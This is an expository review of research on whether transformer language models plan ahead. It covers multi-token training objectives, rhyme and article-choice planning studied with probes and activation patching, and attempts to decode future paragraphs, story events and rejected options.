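The training objective can make a large difference on the star graph. A network that must predict several nodes at once from the centre can't use the Clever Hans cheat for the later ones, because it isn't given the nodes before them. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that this training leads a simplified two-layer transformer to work backward, first attending to the goal and then tracing the path back through the intermediate nodes.

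In practice, the results depend on the details of training. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) tested networks on a star graph with five branches. Two kinds of multi-token training failed even with four output heads, but a network trained to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear reached perfect accuracy. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a network to predict its own next hidden state, which encourages it to compress the past into something like a belief state. The paper reports that this seems to help on star graphs when data is limited, but calls the evidence inconclusive.

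Predicting further ahead can also make next-token predictions worse. Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026), in *LightMTP*, measure this trade-off as

$$\text{anticipation cost} = \frac{\text{increase in next-token loss}}{\text{gain in accuracy on later tokens}}.$$

The loss is in bits per byte of text, and the accuracy is how often linear probes correctly predict later tokens from the last hidden layer. If a method raises the loss by 0.01 bits per byte and the probes' accuracy by two percentage points in total, the loss rises by 0.005 bits per byte for each point of accuracy gained.

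They compared several training objectives on language models with about 1.5 billion parameters. Training models to predict several exact tokens generally made later tokens easier to read from the activations, but it lowered the average score on general benchmarks from 40.4 to between 35.8 and 39.9. Their method, LightMTP, instead trains the network to predict its middle-layer activations up to a few tokens ahead. The LightMTP versions had the lowest anticipation costs, and the standard version scored about as well on the benchmarks as next-token training.

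The added objectives helped most where an early step could spoil a later one. In Countdown, a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. Models trained on next-token prediction solved 46.4% of problems with new targets, compared with up to 56.7% for LightMTP and 58.9% for the best of the other methods. The models trained to look further ahead were less likely to write an equation that made the target impossible to reach. Next-token training therefore left some useful look-ahead unlearned at this scale.

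Diffusion training goes further by having a network revise several future steps together. Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, trained a chess network to fill in its next move along with later positions and moves. It chose Stockfish's move more often than a network trained to output only the next move. The objective may not explain the whole gain, because the diffusion network also refines its answer over several passes, and its training data contains more of Stockfish's analysis. A network that writes out a likely continuation before settling on a move can also use that continuation to change the move, which a network limited to a single forward pass cannot do.

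## Do language models choose an ending before writing towards it?

A language model can't take back a word it has already output. So when a line has to rhyme, an early word can rule out every good ending, much as a wrong first node does on the star graph. A model could avoid this by choosing the last word before it starts the line and fitting the other words to it. Or it could write a sensible line and look for a rhyme only near the end. Both methods can produce good couplets, so finding out which one a model uses requires looking at its activations.

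That evidence can support claims of different strengths. The activations may contain information about the ending that the model doesn't use. The model may use the information, so that changing it changes the text. Or the model may represent several endings, compare them and write the one that comes out best. Only this last case passes the three-part test for search.

### A rhyme word at the line break

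The best-known evidence starts with one couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how the model arrived at "rabbit", using a feature circuit of the kind that Circuit Tracer produces, drawn from a 30-million-feature approximation of the model.

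An important part of the computation that produced the rhyme happened at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which later helped to promote "rabbit" as the last word. The researchers had expected the rhyme and the meaning to be combined only at the end of the line.

The researchers then tested this in the original model. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and strengthened a feature for "green", one position at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. The words between the line break and the last word also depended on these features. The "rabbit" features supported the comparison that begins with "like", and when the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a line that led to "habit" instead.

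They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The line doesn't rhyme, but the words before "green" lead sensibly to it.

This is strong evidence that the model represents a particular word several words before writing it and fits the line to it. It is less clear how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the approximation lacked the right features or the model didn't plan. An injected feature may also be stronger than any that occurs in ordinary use, so the suppression experiments are better evidence of what the model normally does. Since the model's weights aren't public, outside researchers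 can't repeat the work.

### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, built on this result to define latent planning. Under their definition, a model plans if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to output that word or concept later, beyond the next token.
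- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to output earlier words that make the planned word fit.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from naming the city. This would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model doesn't need that representation to predict "is". The definition also excludes text that is merely predictable. For example, a probe could read many future tokens from a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though counting doesn't require a plan.

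Their simplest test checks whether a model chooses correctly between "a" and "an". "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", but only because "accountant" follows. The test set had 353 examples that needed "a" and 105 that needed "an", so a model that always answered "a" would be right 77% of the time. The two smallest models they tested, Qwen-3 with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always answered "a". Larger models did better on the "an" examples, and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of them right.

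In a similar task, the models had to choose "is" or "are" before saying how many animals were left. Small models could work out the number but didn't match the verb to it, and wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

The researchers then looked for features that represent the planned noun. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely in examples the models had answered correctly. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in examples the models had got wrong, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often failed without this change. Multiplying random features didn't help. The interventions hardly affected the examples with "a", which the models tend to predict anyway.

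Noun features, such as one for "accountant", seem to raise the score for "an" largely by activating later features that promote the article, rather than by pointing in a direction that raises its score directly. When Hanna and Ameisen held all other features fixed, so that the noun features could only act directly, the effects became much weaker. A model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but that explanation is much less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the models also planned.

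Both conditions hold here, but over a very short distance, and the ability doesn't transfer reliably. In a Spanish version with "el" and "la", no model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right. The models had few features for the planned nouns, and changing those features had little effect. When the researchers activated the English noun features in unrelated stories, the models often produced the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan in particular situations and don't have a general planning mechanism.

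### Fitting a line to its rhyme

The same models did much worse on couplets, which require planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines to complete. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, but mostly without preparing for the rhyme. Near the end of the second line, features that detect an approaching line ending directed attention back to the end of the first line. This brought in the sound to match. When the researchers strengthened those features early in the line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two words too soon.

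At the end of the first line, they also weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so these features affect the ending. The words before the rhyme changed as well, but those changes didn't help lead to the new rhyme. With the intervention on, the models reached the new rhyme about as often when they continued from the middle of their original line as from the middle of the altered line. With it off, they returned to the original rhyme almost 60% of the time when they continued from the altered line.

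Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, report more backward planning. They studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and changed the rhyme by adding a vector at one position:

$$h \leftarrow h + 1.5\,(\bar h_{\text{new}} - \bar h_{\text{old}}).$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{old}}$ is the average activation at that position over first lines with the old rhyme, and $\bar h_{\text{new}}$ is the average over first lines with the new one. For instance, Gemma 2 9B completes "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it writes "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

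Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words in a line prepare for its rhyme by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then having the model complete what was left. The steered line above would become "Soaring above bathed in a golden". All 23 models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, although the prompt no longer contained anything to rhyme with. Steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

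Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the prompt, so the altered words in the middle had to compete with the original rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed that competition, which makes a weak influence from those words easier to detect. Their test doesn't show when the model chose the rhyme. The words "a golden" make "light" likely, but the model could have chosen the phrase "golden light" just before writing it.

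Other results from both studies fit this late planning. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads carry much of the rhyme information into the second line. In one couplet, the model preferred "every trick" to "sun and rain" by 2.6 points, measured by the scores of their first tokens. Steering put "sun and rain" ahead by 5.48. Patching only the two heads put it ahead by 4.61, reproducing 89% of steering's shift from the original preference. Across four couplets, the heads accounted for 59 to 93% of the shift. They attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they usually affect the next word only towards the end of the second line.

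Hanna and Ameisen found that in some couplets by the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, a feature for the rhyme word was active before the model wrote a short phrase such as "in the night". When they activated such features in fragments of children's stories, the model sometimes wrote a whole phrase that fitted the feature's word, such as "had a recurring dream". Only about 10% of its outputs were coherent, contained the word and had earlier words that fitted it. These models therefore seem able to prepare an ending a few words ahead, but there is little evidence that they shape a whole line around it.

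### Where the rhyme takes effect

All the models that Maar and colleagues tested responded to steering at the last word of the first line. This is weak evidence of a plan, because that word is already in the text and a model can look up its sound when it generates the rhyme. The line break has no sound of its own, so a rhyme represented there is more likely to be preparation for the next line.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two positions in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear probes to predict the word that would end the second line. In the largest model of each family, the probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first word after it. The rhyme comes about eight tokens after the line break on average, and on ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based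 on word frequencies. So the models represent something specific to couplets at the line break.

They then used activation patching to test whether the models depend on this information. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended in "fright" in one version and "fear" in the other. The patch had redirected the rhyme if a vector from the "fear" version made the model end the "fright" couplet with a word like "appear".

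Patching the line break worked well in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, where it redirected up to 63% of rhymes, with the highest rate at layer 33 of 62. Patching the last word of the first line worked in that model's earlier layers and lost most of its effect around layer 30. The model thus seems to copy the rhyme to the line break about halfway through its layers and then use the copy. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect, even though probes could detect the rhyme there. Those models kept using the last word of the first line.

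Replacing the output of any one attention head at the line break had no measurable effect. Replacing the outputs of the five heads that attend most to the rhyme word redirected 46% of rhymes. A stricter test, in which those heads could carry only information from the rhyme word to the line break, redirected 57%, or about 90% of the 63% redirected by replacing the whole vector. These figures are imprecise because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each. The confidence interval for the 63% figure is 48% to 78%.

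Maar and colleagues also found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, which makes the result more credible. Size alone doesn't explain the effect, because Llama 3.1 70B is much larger and Gemma 2 9B is much smaller. Ma and Rui leave open what is different about Gemma 3 27B.

Even in that model, the result doesn't show that the model has chosen an ending. Ma and Rui counted any word with the new rhyme as a success, so the model could have represented only the rhyme sound at the line break and picked "appear" much later. Their prompts also included the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the experiment couldn't test whether the model begins a line differently when it expects a different rhyme. The main evidence that a model represents a particular word at the line break is still the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

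### What pretraining can teach

Testing whether next-token prediction alone can produce such planning requires base models, which have had only pretraining. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a production assistant, so it had further training after that stage. The Qwen-3 models in Hanna and Ameisen's main experiments were instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further to follow requests. Ma and Rui give the family and size of their models but not the training stage.

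Maar and colleagues tested 11 base models and 12 instruction-tuned ones. The instruction-tuned models rhymed better and generally scored higher on measures of planning. But steering also worked in base models, and steering at the line break had a strong effect on both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In a second task, the researchers steered the models at the end of a question towards a different answer, such as "heart" instead of "eye". In all 23 models, this also shifted the choice between "a" and "an" before the answer.

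Hanna and Ameisen compared base and instruction-tuned models on their tasks, but didn't examine the base models' internals. At 1.7 billion parameters and above, the base models were better at predicting "an". Only the instruction-tuned models became good at choosing "is" when one animal was left, perhaps because their later training included more mathematics. Later training can therefore improve this kind of planning, but isn't always necessary for it.

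The next-token loss gives a direct reason to represent an ending early. A network that already represents "accountant" predicts "an" better, which lowers the loss on the next token. The same holds for a poem if the poet chose earlier words to suit the rhyme. In Wu and colleagues' terms, the expected ending is then a breadcrumb. The gain may be small, since most words in a line are predictable without knowing its ending, which could be why smaller models learn to do so little of this. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models start to plan only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce the loss.

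They also suggest that teacher forcing gives models less reason to plan, because the recorded text supplies "an" even when the model fails to predict it. Training by reward on a model's own outputs removes that help, so it may teach models to plan further ahead. None of the experiments here isolates the effect of such training.

### Reading paragraphs and plots in advance

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) looked for plans that cover much more text than a line. They tried to recover a whole paragraph from the activations at the paragraph break before it, working mainly with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model. One method copies the activations into a run with an otherwise empty prompt and lets the model continue. The other trains a linear map from the activations to a vector that summarises a paragraph, and a separate model turns that vector into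 text.

They measured how similar in meaning the recovered paragraphs were to the real ones. Text generated from an empty prompt scored 0.20, and a new paragraph generated from the full context scored 0.82. Copying the activations scored 0.43, the linear map 0.55, and revealing the first five tokens of the real paragraph 0.50. The activations at the break therefore contain about as much usable information as those five tokens. The methods often recovered the subject but seldom the details, and trying to recover an outline of the whole response worked less well.

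The topic of the next paragraph also becomes readable from the model's activations only around the paragraph break. In Gemma-2-9B, the researchers copied activations from positions around the break between two paragraphs on different topics. The text recovered from these activations had a similarity to the second paragraph of 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The activations seem to mostly encode the current paragraph until the model reaches the next one.

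Pochinkov and colleagues say that planning exists wherever such information can be decoded. By Hanna and Ameisen's standard, decoding shows only that the information is present. When the full context is available, the model may recompute the next subject from the earlier text without using the information in the activations at the break.

In a separate experiment, Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. From the last position of the prompt, a probe could often predict which of four common animals the model would choose, with an F1 score of about 0.6 or higher in the best cases. The researchers then replaced the activations at that position, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested this way, however, the output switched to that animal in fewer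 than 10% of cases. Most of the time, the original animal didn't change.

The chosen sentences also contained little preparation for the noun. In "a small, curious fox", the adjectives would suit many other animals equally well. The probe may have detected features of the story that make a fox likely, which the model could use again when it reached the noun.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controlled for predictability in longer stories. Four instruction-tuned models with 24 to 32 billion parameters wrote 500 stories each. Another language model divided these into 23,355 events and labelled each by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. An event could have more than one label. The researchers used linear probes at the end of each event to try to predict the labels of later events.

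The probes beat a baseline based only on how common each label was, for at least four events ahead in all four models. But a story's earlier events also help predict its later ones. If two characters have just quarrelled, a later change in their relationship is likely whether or not the model has planned one. Jung and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of predictor on numerical summaries of the story so far. The probes were significantly better than both of the main text-based predictors only for the next event. For events further ahead, the activations may add nothing to what can be predicted from the existing text.

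The researchers also tried to change the plot by adding a vector associated with social events. In OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, strong steering raised or lowered the share of such events as intended, but made the stories somewhat worse. Steering didn't have a comparable effect on Gemma-4-31B-it, although that model's next event was at least as easy to decode. The vector was added at every token, so a constant push towards social behaviour could explain the result in OLMo even if the model hadn't chosen an event in advance.

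### Looking for the path not taken

A search should leave traces of the options that the model rejects. In *Before the Choice*, a November 2026 preprint, Sion looked for such traces in Gemma-4-31B-it, an instruction-tuned model. Each prompt described a graph in which actions A and B led down separate branches to different rewards, and the model had to answer with the letter of the better action. Gemma solved all 60 of the easier test problems and 48 of 60 harder ones, while three other models did too poorly to be worth examining.

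The main experiment tested whether a probe could identify the second state on the branch the model didn't choose, using the activations just before the model's answer. The probe chose from six candidates and had to be right on both graphs of a related pair, which random guessing would achieve about 2.8% of the time. Sion fixed the method in advance and evaluated it once on unseen graphs. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used only simple features of the prompt and the model's choice.

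Even a better score could have been misleading, because later analysis showed that a decoder might find the unchosen state by identifying the chosen one and eliminating it. Sion therefore built new pairs of graphs. In each pair, the model's choice and the representations of two unchosen candidates were identical, but a different candidate led onwards in each graph. A decoder that relied only on the choice and the candidates would give the same answer for both graphs, so it could be right at most half the time. The probe was right 52.1% of the time, and a difference this small from 50% could easily arise by chance ($p = 0.18$).

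The model may still have represented the other branch. The probe read the activations just before the answer, but the information might be at the earlier positions where the prompt describes the graph, or in a form this kind of probe can't detect. The probe in the main experiment couldn't reliably recover even some labels printed in the prompt. The later one passed its checks but could have missed a small effect. Using a different method and smaller networks, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did find information about valid paths that the networks didn't use.

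The model may also not need the rejected branch at this point. It could find the largest reward in the prompt and trace the connections back to A or B without following the other branch. If a probe did find the rejected branch, that would be evidence that the information is present. Sion separates the presence of information from whether the model works out where the branch leads and whether the result affects its choice. The experiments didn't test either of the last two.

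### One ending or a choice among several

A model can meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions without searching. It could select "accountant" by association with financial records and then choose "an" to match. This is look-ahead, because a future word affects an earlier one, but the model doesn't need to consider a second candidate.

The carrot couplet comes closer to a search because "rabbit" and "habit" are both active before the line begins. This is good evidence that the model represents several options, which is the first part of the three-part test, but much weaker evidence that it compares them. Suppose "rabbit" has a strength of 6 at the line break and "habit" a strength of 3. Both could get 3 from the rhyme, and "rabbit" could get another 3 because rabbits go with carrots. The stronger word would then determine the ending, just as the highest score determines a classifier's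 label. Suppressing "rabbit" would leave "habit" as the strongest candidate, so the switch that Lindsey and colleagues observed could happen without the model comparing the two endings.

In a search, the strengths would depend on where each ending leads, such as whether a sensible line can connect the carrot to a habit. The patching test for chess moves would work here too. If an experimenter changed the model's representation of the line leading to "rabbit" so that it represented a bad enough line, and left the rhyme and the carrot unchanged, the model should switch to "habit". None of these studies has identified such a representation of a possible line. Couplets would suit the experiment better than the article task, because a poem can have several acceptable endings, while a description of someone who handles financial records allows few.
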